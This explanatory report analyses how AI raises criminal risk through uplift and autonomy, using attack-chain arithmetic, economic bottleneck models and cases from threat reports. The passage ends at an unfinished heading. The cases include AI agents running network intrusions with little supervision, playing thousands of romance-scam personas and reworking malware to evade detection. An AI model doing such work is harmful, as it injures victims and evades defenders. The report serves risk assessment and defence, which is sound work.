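# Uplift versus autonomy in AI-assisted criminal operations

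## What an attack chain, uplift and autonomy are

Uplift and autonomy describe two ways an artificial intelligence (AI) system can make crime more dangerous. Uplift means that a person does more harm with the system than they could without it. Autonomy means that the system decides and carries out part of the operation itself, with less involvement from the person. AI developers, governments and security researchers use both ideas to judge how much a new model raises the risk of hacking, fraud or weapons development, but they disagree about which deserves more attention. Much of that disagreement is about what happens when AI improves some steps of a crime but not others.

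### The attack chain

An attack chain is the sequence of steps an attacker must complete, from choosing a target to getting the money or doing the damage. The best-known version comes from *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, a paper by Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin, three analysts at the American defence contractor Lockheed Martin. The paper adapts the military "kill chain", the steps by which armed forces find, track and strike a target, to computer intrusions, and divides an intrusion into seven phases. The intruder studies and picks a target (reconnaissance), prepares a malicious file (weaponization), gets it to the victim (delivery) and triggers it there (exploitation). The intruder then plants software that keeps the way in open (installation) and sets up a channel for controlling the machine from outside (command and control). Only then can the intruder pursue the goal of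 the attack, typically stealing data (actions on objectives).

They call it a chain because "any one deficiency will interrupt the entire process". A defender therefore needs to block only one phase to stop an attempt. The intruder may well try again, but any reused tools give the defender something to recognise.

Hutchins and colleagues wrote about intrusions that people ran by hand. They distinguished these from self-spreading worms, a risk that anti-virus software had already much reduced. Their focus on human intruders is now dated. In the sixth phase of their model, the intruder gains "hands on the keyboard" access to the victim's network, but whether that intruder is a person or an AI is now an open question.

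MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, keeps a more detailed catalogue called ATT&CK, which sorts attackers' behaviour into tactics and techniques. A tactic is the reason for an action, such as getting passwords, and a technique is a particular way of doing it. The part of ATT&CK that covers company networks lists 15 tactics, including initial access, lateral movement (going from one machine to others), exfiltration (taking data out) and impact (manipulating or destroying systems). MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for October list 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques, and add an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure to the recorded campaigns. MITRE split one tactic in two in April, according to its *Updates* (2026) for that month, so older sources list 14. Few attacks need all 15 tactics, so ATT&CK is more useful for naming what attackers do than for laying out the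 order in which they do it.

Both lists end before cash-out, the step in which a criminal, unlike a spy, has to turn the stolen data into spendable money. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, includes this step in its September threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). The report's outline of data thefts by suspected affiliates of the ShinyHunters extortion group ends with a stage for making money through resale, direct theft or extortion.

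Fraud is also a chain of steps, even when nobody breaks into anything. In one case Anthropic describes, a China-based studio built more than 20 dating apps, got them past the app stores' reviewers, matched users with invented people, kept the conversations going and charged for further messages. Claude played more than 4,700 of these personas over two weeks in April 2026, in conversation with at least 25,000 people. Claude could not make live video calls, so the studio hired real people to make them, roughly one for every three AI personas. A victim who grew suspicious and never saw a live face might stop paying.

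Weapons programmes are also chains, but they are slower and involve more physical work. Hutchins and colleagues point to an earlier model of bomb attacks that runs from the attackers' funding to the attack itself. In one of Anthropic's cases, a cell in Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for a rocket, test-fired the rocket, and came back within hours to ask why the test had apparently failed. In another, a Russian buyer used Claude only to find suppliers and draft procurement paperwork. Claude helped each of them with some links of a weapons programme, but they still needed all the others.

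### An invented gang

A hypothetical gang breaks into company networks, steals data and demands money for keeping it private. Its members can work a combined 400 hours a month and spend 100 hours on each attempt, so they make four attempts a month. Each attempt is a chain of six steps.

| Step | Chance of success | Share of attempts still going afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a target | 0.8 | 80% |
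| Getting in | 0.5 | 40% |
| Moving through the network | 0.5 | 20% |
| Finding valuable data | 0.8 | 16% |
| Making the victim pay | 0.5 | 8% |
| Cash-out | 0.8 | 6.4% |

Multiplying the chances of success at each step gives 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.064, or 6.4% per attempt. At four attempts a month, the gang can expect 0.256 successes a month, or about one every four months, and it works about 1,560 hours per success. More than nine in ten attempts fail, even though the gang has at least an even chance at every step.

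These numbers rely on two simplifications: every failed attempt takes the full 100 hours, and the steps are independent. In practice, a gang would drop a hopeless attempt early, and a company that is hard to enter is probably hard to move around in too. Professional risk models have a similar structure. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) starts from the tactics an attack requires, the chance of success at each and the damage a success does. It has experts estimate how AI changes those quantities, then runs many random simulations to reflect the experts' uncertainty in the total.

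A bottleneck, or weak link, is the step that most limits how often an attacker succeeds or how many attacks the attacker can run. Three of the gang's steps fail half the time, which lowers its success rate. A step that never failed but took most of the 100 hours would also limit the gang, by reducing the number of attempts it could make. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) defines a bottleneck from the defender's side, as a stage that puts significant hurdles in the attacker's way and is therefore a good place to disrupt the attack. The researchers looked for such stages in records of past breaches and asked experts about the relative cost of each phase. They concede that the answers are subjective and depend on context.

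### Uplift: compared with what, and for whom

Uplift is how much more harm an actor can do with AI than with only the other tools and people available. The baseline is what the same actor could do without the AI system. A claim of uplift means little without a specified actor and baseline.

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, turn the definition into a ratio:

U = performance with AI ÷ performance without AI

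The people without AI still have search engines, published documents and ordinary software, because a real criminal would have them. A ratio of 1 means that the AI added nothing. If an AI system raised the gang's success rate from 6.4% to 12.8%, its uplift on that measure would be 2. If someone could not do the task at all without AI, the denominator is zero and the ratio is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat an infinite ratio as a warning that an incapable person has become a threat. That warning is useful, but the ratio does not measure harm. A beginner whose chance of success rises from zero to one in a thousand has infinite uplift but will probably steal nothing, while the gang would collect twice as often with an uplift of only 2.

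The choice of baseline can change the uplift figure considerably. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* starts from an attacker who makes little or no use of AI. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer's policy that instead requires "material uplift" beyond other publicly available research or tools. Suppose an older, free model had already brought the gang to 10%. The new model's uplift is then 12.8 ÷ 10, or 1.28, compared with 2 when the baseline is a gang with no AI. Both figures are correct, but 2 measures the effect of AI as a whole, while 1.28 measures what the release of this particular model adds.

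The same policy's threshold for weapons of mass destruction concerns a person with no expertise in the subject, while its threshold for hacking concerns someone moderately skilled, with roughly an undergraduate's understanding. The actor's skill matters because a beginner may need advice that an expert would find useless, but may be unable to operate a tool that would help the expert.

Anthropic looks at three dimensions of uplift: speed, scale and depth. As an example of speed, the attackers in one intrusion went from a single stolen developer credential to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Scale is the number of victims an actor can handle; another attacker broke into one software provider and took data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers. Depth is less clearly defined, but seems to cover both how far an actor gets inside a target and how much expert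 knowledge the actor can draw on. Operators often sent Claude into networks they did not understand and left the specifics to it. For the invented gang, speed would cut the 100 hours, scale would raise the number of attempts, and depth would improve the odds of success at a step or increase the amount stolen.

Rodriguez and colleagues instead distinguish capability uplift, which lets more people launch sophisticated attacks, from throughput uplift, which makes attacks faster and more numerous. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) calls the second kind volume uplift and defines it as the number of attempts per actor times the number of actors with AI, divided by the same product without AI. The formula includes people who may attempt attacks only because of AI, whom a study of one gang would miss. The paper also defines target uplift as a shift to larger,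 richer and often better-defended victims.

These measures rest on different kinds of evidence. Vaccaro and colleagues call for experiments that test people alone, AI alone, and the two together. Anthropic observed real attackers and had no comparison group without AI, so its statements about uplift are investigators' informed judgements about what the attackers would otherwise have managed.

### Autonomy: what is left to the person

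Autonomy is how much of an operation the AI decides and carries out without a person stepping in. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue that autonomy is separate from ability, because a developer can set the same capable system either to ask before every action or to run unattended. They grade autonomy by the user's role, from operator at the lowest level to observer at the highest.

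For crime the practical test is what remains for the operator, the person who directs the attack:

- The work itself. The AI answers questions or drafts material, and the operator acts.
- Approval. The AI prepares each action and waits for a yes.
- The choice of targets. The operator decides whom to attack and perhaps sets some limits, and the AI does the rest.
- Nothing. The AI picks the targets too, and people learn of the result afterwards or not at all.

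*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), on the use of AI in building and testing software, draws its most important line between the second and third of these situations, where a person stops approving each action and only sets limits in advance. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) draws the line further along, counting a system as an autonomous weapon only if it selects its own targets from a permitted set and chooses its own actions, without a human approving each attack.

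Anthropic found criminals and spies across most of this range. Some used Claude as an engineering assistant in conversation. Some had it run commands inside victims' networks while a person made each targeting decision. Others left groups of AI agents working for hours or days with very little supervision. Even so, people mostly chose the targets, reviewed the results and handled the moneymaking themselves.

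End-to-end automation means that the AI completes every step of the chain with no human work in between, so it is a stricter condition than high autonomy. If an AI system did everything for the invented gang between getting in and finding the data, it would be highly autonomous, but the gang would still have to make the victim pay and launder the proceeds. A system that completes the whole chain once may still need people in other situations. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) places systems that can execute a whole attack sequence in specific, well-defined scenarios at a middle level of its scale. It reserves the top level, which it calls aspirational, for systems that need no person under any conditions.

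### Why they are separate axes

Anthropic writes that "autonomy and harm are separate axes", and in several of the most serious break-ins in its report, a person directed every step of the operation. Its cases cover every combination of high or low autonomy with high or low harm, though classifying each one is a matter of judgement.

High uplift and high autonomy occurred together in the spring of 2026, when a single French-speaking activist attacked European political parties, media and think-tanks. The activist's AI agents did reconnaissance and looked for flaws with little supervision. The activist got inside at least 14 of the 42 organisations that Anthropic tracked as targets.

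Uplift can also be high when autonomy is low. One consultant, probably based in Bamako, used Claude as the main engineering workforce for a surveillance platform for Mali's state intelligence service, built to monitor about 25 million SIM cards. Claude wrote software under the consultant's direction and did not run the surveillance, but it let one person do work that would normally take a staff.

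The reverse happened with a French advertising agency, whose automated pipeline published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages on some 70 fake news sites. Hardly anyone engaged with them. AI greatly increased the agency's output but barely increased the harm it did, so the uplift was low if uplift is defined by harm. However, Anthropic closed the account early, so the operation may not have had time to find an audience.

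Uplift and autonomy were both low in the case of a researcher who spent weeks asking older Claude models about avian influenza. The researcher planned and ran the project, and Claude helped with analysis, study design and writing. Anthropic found that this help was mainly clerical, but judged the work worrying because the pathogen has pandemic potential. Anthropic does not claim that the researcher meant harm.

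If uplift and autonomy can vary separately like this, anyone assessing how dangerous a model is has to decide which to watch. One view is that partial help at many steps is the main danger, because modest gains multiply along the chain and are available to any criminal with access to a model. A second view is that the hardest remaining step sets the limit, so help elsewhere adds little until attackers get past it. A third is that full automation is the threshold that matters, because as long as any step needs a person, the number of attacks is limited by the hours people can work.

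## The case that partial help at many steps is the main danger

Anthropic's threat intelligence team considers the risk from AI "more pronounced across the cyber kill chain", the series of stages in an attack, than in the production of exploits alone. An attacker who has help at every stage can work faster and reach more systems with fewer resources. Many commentators worry most about exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a flaw in software, and the team agrees that an AI system producing them in bulk would be dangerous. But the intrusions it investigated between December 2025 and August 2026 mostly relied on familiar ways in, such as stolen passwords, phishing and devices without current security updates. Labour, however, had become cheaper. Studying targets, building tools and sorting stolen data used to take a staff, and operators now hand much of that work to models running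 in parallel.

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, made a similar argument after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model that can find and exploit unknown software flaws by itself. According to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* (2026), fears of autonomous attacks are understandable but misplaced for now, because the urgent problem is that AI makes existing methods cheaper and available to more people. Its representative case is the breach of Mexican government agencies, in which one capable operator used AI heavily but still directed every stage.

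Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has reached much the same conclusion. In May 2025, its *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* predicted that AI would increase the volume and impact of intrusions by improving existing techniques. The NCSC published its annual review in November 2026 alongside *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (2026), an assessment that looks ahead to 2028. According to *AI didn’t create the weaknesses, it’s revealed them* (2026), a summary of the review by the trade association techUK, none of the AI use that the NCSC observed in real attacks had enabled a new class of attack. Richard Horne, who runs the NCSC, still sees a real prospect of an unprecedented rise in incidents, but "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us", as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Chief Warns of AI Ransomware Threat to UK Critical Infrastructure*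 (2026). He is concerned that attackers can now find and exploit long-tolerated weaknesses on a far larger scale.

These organisations disagree about how much exploits matter. In its 2025 assessment, the NCSC expected the most significant development to come from AI-assisted research into software flaws, a step Anthropic thinks others overrate. Yet Anthropic's report describes a Chinese-speaking group whose automated workflow found more than a dozen possible unknown flaws in one month. None of Anthropic's hacking cases involved a Mythos-class model, and CSIS notes that Mythos Preview developed working exploits 72.4% of the time in testing. So the evidence that exploits matter less than help along the whole chain comes from attackers who lacked one of the models best at writing exploits. In a later post, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), the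 NCSC warns that progress in the most advanced models changes the risk calculation for every organisation.

### When a person and an AI cover each other's gaps

The argument for taking partial help seriously starts from the premise that an attack is feasible if, at each step, either the person or the AI is good enough. Suppose an attack has four steps. A person succeeds 90% of the time at two of them and 10% at the other two, and an AI system's success rates are reversed.

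| Who does the work | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Whole attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person alone | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8% |
| The AI alone | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8% |
| Whichever is better at the step | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 66% |

Working alone, the person and the AI each fail more than 99 times in 100. If they divide the steps according to what each is good at, they succeed about two times in three, 81 times as often as either would alone.

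In general, if p is the person's chance of success at a step and a is the AI's, the pair's chance of completing the attack is the product of the larger number at each step:

P(pair) = max(p₁, a₁) × max(p₂, a₂) × max(p₃, a₃) × max(p₄, a₄)

Dividing this by the person's own chance gives the uplift. Each step where the AI is better than the person multiplies the uplift by a ÷ p. The other steps leave it unchanged, however bad the AI is at them, because the person does them. In the example, the AI is better at two steps, by a factor of 9 each, so the uplift is 9 × 9 = 81.

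Testing the AI alone would not reveal this. An evaluator who ran the system through all four steps without human help would record a 0.8% success rate and might reasonably conclude that it posed little danger. The result would also be the same for every prospective user, even though someone with the same strengths as the AI would gain nothing from using it. Testing the person and the AI together, as Vaccaro and colleagues recommend, would show the difference.

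The calculation assumes a perfect division of labour, but a real operator may not know which steps to hand over. If a coin toss decided who did each step, the average chance of success per step would be 50%. The pair would still complete 6.25% of its attacks, nearly eight times the rate of the person working alone.

### How small gains multiply

AI can have a large effect even if it helps only a little at each step. Suppose it makes the invented gang 1.2 times as likely to succeed at each of its six steps, so that an 80% chance becomes 96% and a 50% chance becomes 60%. The gang's success rate per attempt rises about threefold (1.2⁶ = 2.99), from 6.4% to 19.1%. The gang can then expect a success about every six weeks instead of every four months, and the work per success falls from about 1,560 hours to about 520.

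Perfect help with a single step would achieve less. If AI raised the gang's chance of getting in from 50% to 100% and changed nothing else, its successes would only double. CSIS reports that Microsoft found a larger gain at one step, with people 4.5 times as likely to click on an AI-generated phishing email as on a traditional one. If the steps after the click stay as hard as before, 4.5 times as many clicks can produce at most 4.5 times as many successful attacks, and probably fewer, since the extra people who click may not have the access the attacker needs.

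Small gains are also hard to detect. An experimenter needs nearly 400 trials with AI and as many without to distinguish a 60% success rate from a 50% one by the usual statistical standards. A smaller study could easily find no significant effect at any of the six steps even if AI had tripled the gang's overall success rate.

The multiplied gains are limited because no step can succeed more than 100% of the time. The gang's 80% steps can improve by a factor of 1.25 at most. After the gains described above, those three steps can barely improve further, so any large additional gain has to come from the three that still fail 40% of the time.

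### Four routes from help to harm

When each attempt takes less labour, criminals can make more attempts. More victims also become worth attacking, which is why Anthropic expects criminals to go after targets that used to be marginal. Suppose the gang's members value their time at $30 an hour. At 1,560 hours per success, each success must bring in about $47,000 on average for the gang to break even. If AI improves the gang's odds as above and also halves the hours per attempt, the gang needs about 260 hours per success and breaks even at about $7,900. It then becomes profitable to attack a small firm that could pay only $10,000. The gang can also make eight attempts a month instead of four, which, combined with the better odds, raises its number of successes about sixfold.

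Direct evidence that AI has led to more attempts is weaker than it looks. CSIS cites a report by the security company CrowdStrike that attacks by adversaries who use AI rose 89% from 2024 to 2025. That count would rise even if existing attackers started using AI without launching more attacks.

AI may also let more people attack. The NCSC expected in 2025 that skilled criminals would sell AI-enabled tools as a service, which would give novices a lift "from a low base". CSIS mentions one such tool on sale for as little as $300, but adds that these products often make significant errors. Anthropic is more confident that people no longer need to be sophisticated attackers to carry out sophisticated attacks. Two members of the Chinese-speaking group, which targeted roughly fifty organisations, were undergraduates. However, they were hardly beginners, since they were studying computing and communications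 and one had been an intern at a security company.

AI also brings harder targets within reach. Some organisations used to be protected by unusual systems that intruders could not understand. Anthropic thinks this protection has gone, because a model can work out an obscure configuration for someone who has never seen one. Suppose the gang attacks a well-defended company, where its chances of getting in and of moving through the network are each 25%. Without AI, it would succeed in 1.6% of attempts. With the same 1.2-fold gains, it would succeed in 4.8%, not far below the 6.4% it used to manage against ordinary companies.

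Meanwhile, defenders have less time. When a software maker announces a flaw and issues a fix, its customers have to install the fix before attackers exploit the flaw. The NCSC said in 2025 that this interval had shrunk to days and that AI would shorten it further. CSIS reports that attackers now start scanning for vulnerable systems within minutes of an announcement. Recognising an attacker's tools may also be less useful to defenders than it was. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage group whose AI agents checked whether security products had detected its malware and reworked any that had been detected. Anthropic concludes that capable attackers can now, "at least in theory", get around new detections faster than defenders can produce them.

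### Do mid-level groups gain most?

CSIS argues that AI helps moderately skilled attackers most. It relies on CrowdStrike's assessment that moderately resourced groups are "highly likely to benefit the most from using AI in their operations". The examples are Akira, a criminal gang that has hit more than 250 organisations, and North Korea's state hackers. Groups like these know enough to check and use a model's output, but they used to lack the resources to match the best attackers' speed and scale.

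Elite groups already had those resources. APT28, a Russian state group also known as Fancy Bear, built AI into its malware, but CrowdStrike found no meaningful increase in effectiveness. Beginners, by contrast, often cannot tell when a model has made a mistake. According to CSIS, the ransomware programs FunkLocker and RALord have the same encryption flaws because both drew on templates from a chatbot called WormGPT.

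The four-step example shows the same pattern. In it, three people use the AI system described earlier, which is good at two steps and bad at the other two.

| User | Chance at each step without AI | Success alone | Success with AI | Extra successes per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 0.1 at all four | 0.01% | 0.8% | 8 |
| Mid-level | 0.9 at two, 0.1 at two | 0.8% | 66% | 648 |
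| Expert | 0.9 at all four | 66% | 66% | 0 |

The beginner's chances also rise 81-fold, but more than 99% of the beginner's attempts still fail. The expert's odds stay the same, although AI might save time. As a group, beginners would have to make 81 times as many attempts as mid-level attackers to add the same number of successful crimes. That could happen if AI drew very large numbers of new people into crime.

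The real-world evidence for the claim about mid-level groups is thin. CrowdStrike's assessment is expert judgement, and Akira's total of 250 victims measures how active the gang is, but not how many victims it would have had without AI. Anthropic's cases also fit the claim poorly. The Russian espionage group used AI at every stage of its operations and, in Anthropic's view, gained a good deal, though it was presumably already well resourced. Anthropic thinks AI has closed the gap between states and everyone else, including individuals working alone. The claim is plausible, but nobody has tested it against a comparison group.

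People get the most from AI at the steps they are worst at, yet CSIS says they need enough knowledge to check the results. Both can be true if checking work is easier than doing it. This is often so in a break-in, because the intruder can tell whether they got in. A fault in ransomware's encryption is harder to notice, and the gang may learn of it only when a victim recovers the files without paying.

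### North Korea's remote workers

A North Korean employment scheme is the fullest example CSIS gives of AI helping at every stage while people remain in charge. The operators, known to security companies as Jasper Sleet or Famous Chollima, get remote jobs at Western technology firms under false identities. The jobs bring in money and can give the operators access to information. An operator has to invent a convincing applicant, pass the interview, do the job well enough to keep it, and stay in character with colleagues.

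AI helps with each of these steps. According to CSIS, the operators use it to create images for the false identity and to disguise themselves in video interviews. It also helps them manage messages across several accounts, and coding assistants help them do the job itself. With this help, one operator can hold three or four jobs at once. OpenAI has confirmed that operators used its models for employment-related questions, interview preparation and coding assignments.

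None of these tools could run the scheme. A coding assistant cannot attend an interview as a particular person, and an image generator cannot do a job. The operator combines the tools and does the rest. Much of the help also looks the same as legitimate use, since honest applicants prepare for interviews with chatbots and honest programmers use coding assistants. A developer that looked only at those requests would have little reason to suspect a crime.

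CSIS says the operations netted about $2.02 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, but it does not break the sum down. The figure probably does not measure the remote-job scheme, which mainly brings in wages. North Korean hackers also steal cryptocurrency directly, and the figure may well be the total for all North Korean cryptocurrency theft that year.

### Is this only efficiency?

A sceptic can accept all of these cases and still think they are a modest problem. If AI only makes old crimes easier to commit, defenders already know how to respond. CSIS itself calls the shift "a change in timelines, not in type". NCSC figures reported in ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* (2026) support this view. They show that 88% of incidents at large organisations began by one of four familiar routes: flaws in public-facing applications, phishing, misuse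 of valid accounts, and remote services.

Proponents of this view reply that a large enough drop in the time and money an attack takes changes who gets attacked. Many organisations have lived with old software and weak passwords for years without harm, partly because no attacker had the time to find them. This is Horne's point about tolerated weaknesses. The same drop made a target of the small firm that could pay $10,000, without anyone having to invent a new technique.

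The size of the effect so far is uncertain. The NCSC received 1,831 reports of cyber attacks in the year to August 2026, 80 of them nationally significant, according to techUK's *NCSC Annual Review* (2026). But that total includes both attacks that depended on AI and attacks that would have happened without it.

Defenders can become more efficient too, and their gains multiply in the same way. If a company cut the gang's chances at each of the six steps by a factor of 1.2, the gang's success rate would fall from 19.1% back to 6.4%. Defence in depth, which CSIS recommends, follows this logic. A company puts controls at many points so that one failure does not give an intruder everything. The NCSC expects well-resourced organisations to gain most from defensive AI while those with old technology fall behind. If so, the extra harm would fall mainly on victims who were already the easiest to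 attack.

### Where the arithmetic can fail

The threefold gain holds only if help at one step does not change the difficulty of the next. Suppose the gang tries to enter 100 companies. Without AI, it gets into 50 and moves through the networks of 25. With AI, it gets into 60, and if it moves through 60% of those networks, the total is 36. But the ten extra companies are probably better defended than the other 50. If the gang moves through 30 of the 50 networks but only two of the extra ten, the total is only 32, and the gain over the two steps is 1.28 instead of 1.44. Over six steps, the shortfall could be considerable.

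A gang that relies on one model at every step also loses all six improvements at once if the developer closes its account. But stolen access makes this safeguard less reliable. Anthropic found that the French-speaking activist who attacked European political parties ran a month-long campaign entirely on other people's access keys.

The 81-fold gain depends on the person and the AI being weak at different steps. If they share one weak step, the pair succeeds 7.3% of the time and the uplift drops from 81 to 9. If they share both, the uplift is 1, meaning the AI adds nothing. Some overlap seems likely, because a step such as cash-out may be hard for both a newcomer to crime and a model. As long as both have only a 10% chance at one step, the pair cannot succeed more than 10% of the time, however good the AI becomes at the other three.

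## The case that the hardest remaining step sets the limit

On the second view, most crimes have a step that neither the operator nor the AI does well, often cash-out. AI that writes better phishing emails or gets into more networks would then do little extra harm until something also made cash-out easier. Two economic models of legitimate production formalize this argument, but they differ on how much help at the easy steps is worth.

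### Kremer's O-ring model

The economist Michael Kremer named his model after the seals that failed on the space shuttle Challenger. The shuttle had thousands of components, but it exploded because one kind, the O-rings, malfunctioned in the cold. In Kremer's *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (1993), making a product takes n tasks, and each worker has a quality q between 0 and 1. This is the share of the product's value that survives, on average, when that worker does the task. A worker with a q of 0.95 might do the task perfectly 95% of the time and ruin the product the other 5%, or might always lower its value by 5%. Expected output is:

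E(y) = kᵅ × (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ) × n × B

k is the amount of capital, such as machinery, and α determines how strongly output responds to it. B is output per worker with one unit of capital when nobody makes a mistake. The product in brackets is the important part for crime, and it is the same calculation that gave the invented gang its 6.4% success rate.

As in the gang's chain, raising one step's success rate raises total output by the same proportion, so help at an easy step adds only a little. Perfecting a step that already works 95% of the time increases output by about 5%, while perfecting one that works 10% of the time multiplies output by ten.

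A low success rate at one step also reduces the absolute gain from AI help at another. Suppose the gang's cash-out worked only 8% of the time instead of 80%. AI that doubled the gang's chance of getting into networks would still double its successes, but only from about one every three years to one every 20 months. In Kremer's terms, an improvement at one task is worth more when people do the other tasks well.

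Kremer assumes that a firm cannot make up for poor quality with quantity. For example, two mediocre chefs cannot replace one good one. Some steps of a crime are like that, but others allow retries, and a cheap, mediocre AI can do well at those. If each attempt at a step has a 10% chance of success, an attacker who can make ten independent attempts has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. A step is more likely to remain a bottleneck if failure ends the operation or alerts the victim.

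The order of the steps also matters. In a variant of Kremer's model, workers do the tasks in sequence and can stop when something goes wrong. The best workers end up at the later stages, where a mistake destroys more finished work. Kremer's example is Rembrandt, who added the face and hands after his assistants had prepared the canvas and painted most of the figure. Only 8 in 100 of the gang's attempts reach cash-out, so each one that does represents 1,250 hours of labour. By Kremer's logic, the gang would give the early steps to AI and keep its most reliable person for the cash-out. Anthropic did find that people mostly handled the moneymaking themselves, although they may have been unwilling to trust anyone or anything else with it.

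### When the scarcest input sets the total

The other model carries the name of Wassily Leontief, an economist who studied how industries depend on one another. It describes production that needs its inputs in fixed proportions. A factory with 400 wheels and 60 engines can build 60 four-wheeled cars, and more wheels will not help it build another. If x is the amount of each input available and a is the amount that one unit of output requires, then:

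output = the smallest of x₁ ÷ a₁, x₂ ÷ a₂, …, xₙ ÷ aₙ

Help with any input except the scarcest adds nothing. This claim is much stronger than Kremer's, and supporters of the second view need it to argue that partial help is harmless.

Suppose all the gang's payments go through a single launderer, who completes one job every four months. Without AI, the gang has about three successes a year, which is as many as the launderer can handle. With the modest gains described earlier at every step, it would have about nine, but the launderer could still handle only three.

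| Paid crimes per year | One launderer | Three launderers |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 3 | 3 |
| With AI | 3 | 9 |

If the gang has only one launderer, using AI to triple its successful extortions earns it nothing more, because the launderer can't handle any more money. Hiring two more launderers without using AI would not help either, because they would have no work. The gang's income triples only if it uses AI and hires the two launderers.

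This result depends on every payment being the same size. If payments were equally likely to be $20,000, $50,000 or $80,000, the gang could send the launderer the largest of every three. The average payment laundered would rise from $50,000 to $70,000, so AI would increase the gang's income by 40% even though the launderer worked no faster. The extra victims would suffer whether or not the gang could spend their money, so a limit on profit would limit harm only if criminals stopped attacking when they could not collect.

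Kremer's model describes a limit on the chance that an attempt succeeds, and Leontief's describes a limit on how many attempts can pass through a step in a given time. A real gang faces both, so to know whether AI will increase its crimes, an analyst has to find out which steps often fail and which have spare capacity.

Two recent papers apply these models to AI in ordinary work. In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) use Kremer's multiplicative model and assume each worker has a fixed amount of time. When a machine takes over one task, the worker can spend longer on the others and do them better, so help with an easy step can improve a hard one. This would do little for a gang whose bottleneck is an outside launderer. Gans and Goldfarb also argue that indices that add up each task's exposure to AI will overstate how many workers it displaces. They write that what matters is "not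 average task exposure but the structure of bottlenecks". The same objection applies to a threat assessment that averages a model's scores across the steps of an attack.

*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and Immorlica, 2026) uses a Leontief model in which a firm can give AI an unbroken run of steps. In the model, the gains depend on how many steps suit AI and whether those steps are adjacent. A firm may give AI a step that people do better if it falls in the middle of a run. For a network intrusion, this suggests that AI could take over a long stretch between getting in and finding the data, including parts it does poorly, while people still handle the cash-out. The model concerns cost-minimising firms, and nobody has tested whether criminals divide their work in the same way.

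### Three conditions for more attacks

The Golden Gate Institute for AI, advised by a panel of security experts, turned the bottleneck argument into a forecasting method in *The Cybersecurity Equilibrium*. The paper argues that automating part of an attack need not lead to many more successful attacks. It calls a step rate-limiting if repeating it brings steeply diminishing returns. For instance, an attacker who can write unlimited scam emails soon runs out of employees whose names and interests are easy to find.

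According to the Institute's *Attack Chain Analyses*, an advance in AI will significantly increase the rate of a given kind of attack if three conditions hold:

- The advance helps with all the rate-limiting steps.
- More attacks do not provoke a response that brings the number back down, which the Institute calls a thermostatic effect.
- The advance does not help defenders to the same degree.

These conditions are meant to identify large increases. The Institute accepts that an advance that fails one will usually still have some effect.

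Thermostatic effects include arrests, sanctions, better security and more cautious victims. One ransomware gang apologised after an affiliate attacked a children's hospital, apparently because it feared the consequences. A member of the Institute's panel described a faster effect, in which ransomware groups all use a cheap new exploit as soon as it appears and run out of vulnerable victims within a couple of weeks. AI that sped up those attacks might only make the groups run out of victims sooner.

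On the third condition, the Institute thinks tools that find software flaws favour defenders who use them before releasing the software. After release, attackers can move faster because a company has to test a fix before installing it everywhere. Rapid AI progress should therefore help attackers, at least until it slows.

The Institute applied the method to targeted phishing, in which the attacker writes to a chosen person, and to denial-of-service attacks, which overwhelm a website or network with traffic until it stops working.

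| Attack | What limits it now | The Institute's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Deceiving many people into giving up money or passwords | Finding targets, writing to them and answering replies | Likely to increase with AI agents |
| Deceiving a few valuable people | The same work, plus a small supply of suitable victims | May not increase |
| Phishing that leads to a break-in across a company's network | The same work, plus moving between systems, gaining privileges and finding valuable data | May increase with specially trained agents; a large increase may need AI as capable as a human expert |
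| Denial of service with generic traffic | Supplies of easily hijacked machines and of profitable, unprotected victims | Marginal growth |
| Denial of service tailored to each website | Adapting the attack to each victim | Likely to increase |

The two kinds of denial of service show why the method should be applied to one attack at a time. For one kind, AI can study a website and tailor an attack to it, which used to take too much work to repeat for many victims. But it cannot create more of the badly secured machines that criminals hijack for the other kind. In phishing, AI meets the first condition most easily when the criminal only needs a conversation, and less easily when the conversation is the way into a company's network.

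The second condition gives less protection than it seems to. The Institute expects the authorities to increase detection and prosecution only if attacks become much worse, so a moderate increase in attacks might provoke no response. An attacker can also avoid a response by improving each attempt instead of making more attempts. The Institute lists this among the most dangerous uses of AI, and attempts improve in this way when small gains multiply across the steps of an attack.

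The forecasts rest on judgement and come from the Institute's *AI and Cybersecurity*, which describes itself as an early, partial draft. Its scale of AI ability starts at GPT-4, a 2023 model, and assumes that agents may need human help to move through a network. Some attackers have since passed that point. Anthropic describes an affiliate of the ShinyHunters extortion group that used AI agents for nearly all the work of taking more than 2,100 sets of access tokens, covering over 40 companies, in about 34 hours. The middle steps of an attack are therefore a less reliable barrier than the Institute expected, and limiting attacks depends more on how hard the last step is, making money from them. The Institute's phishing analysis lists the bottleneck for that step only as "Depends".

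### Evidence that collecting the money is hard

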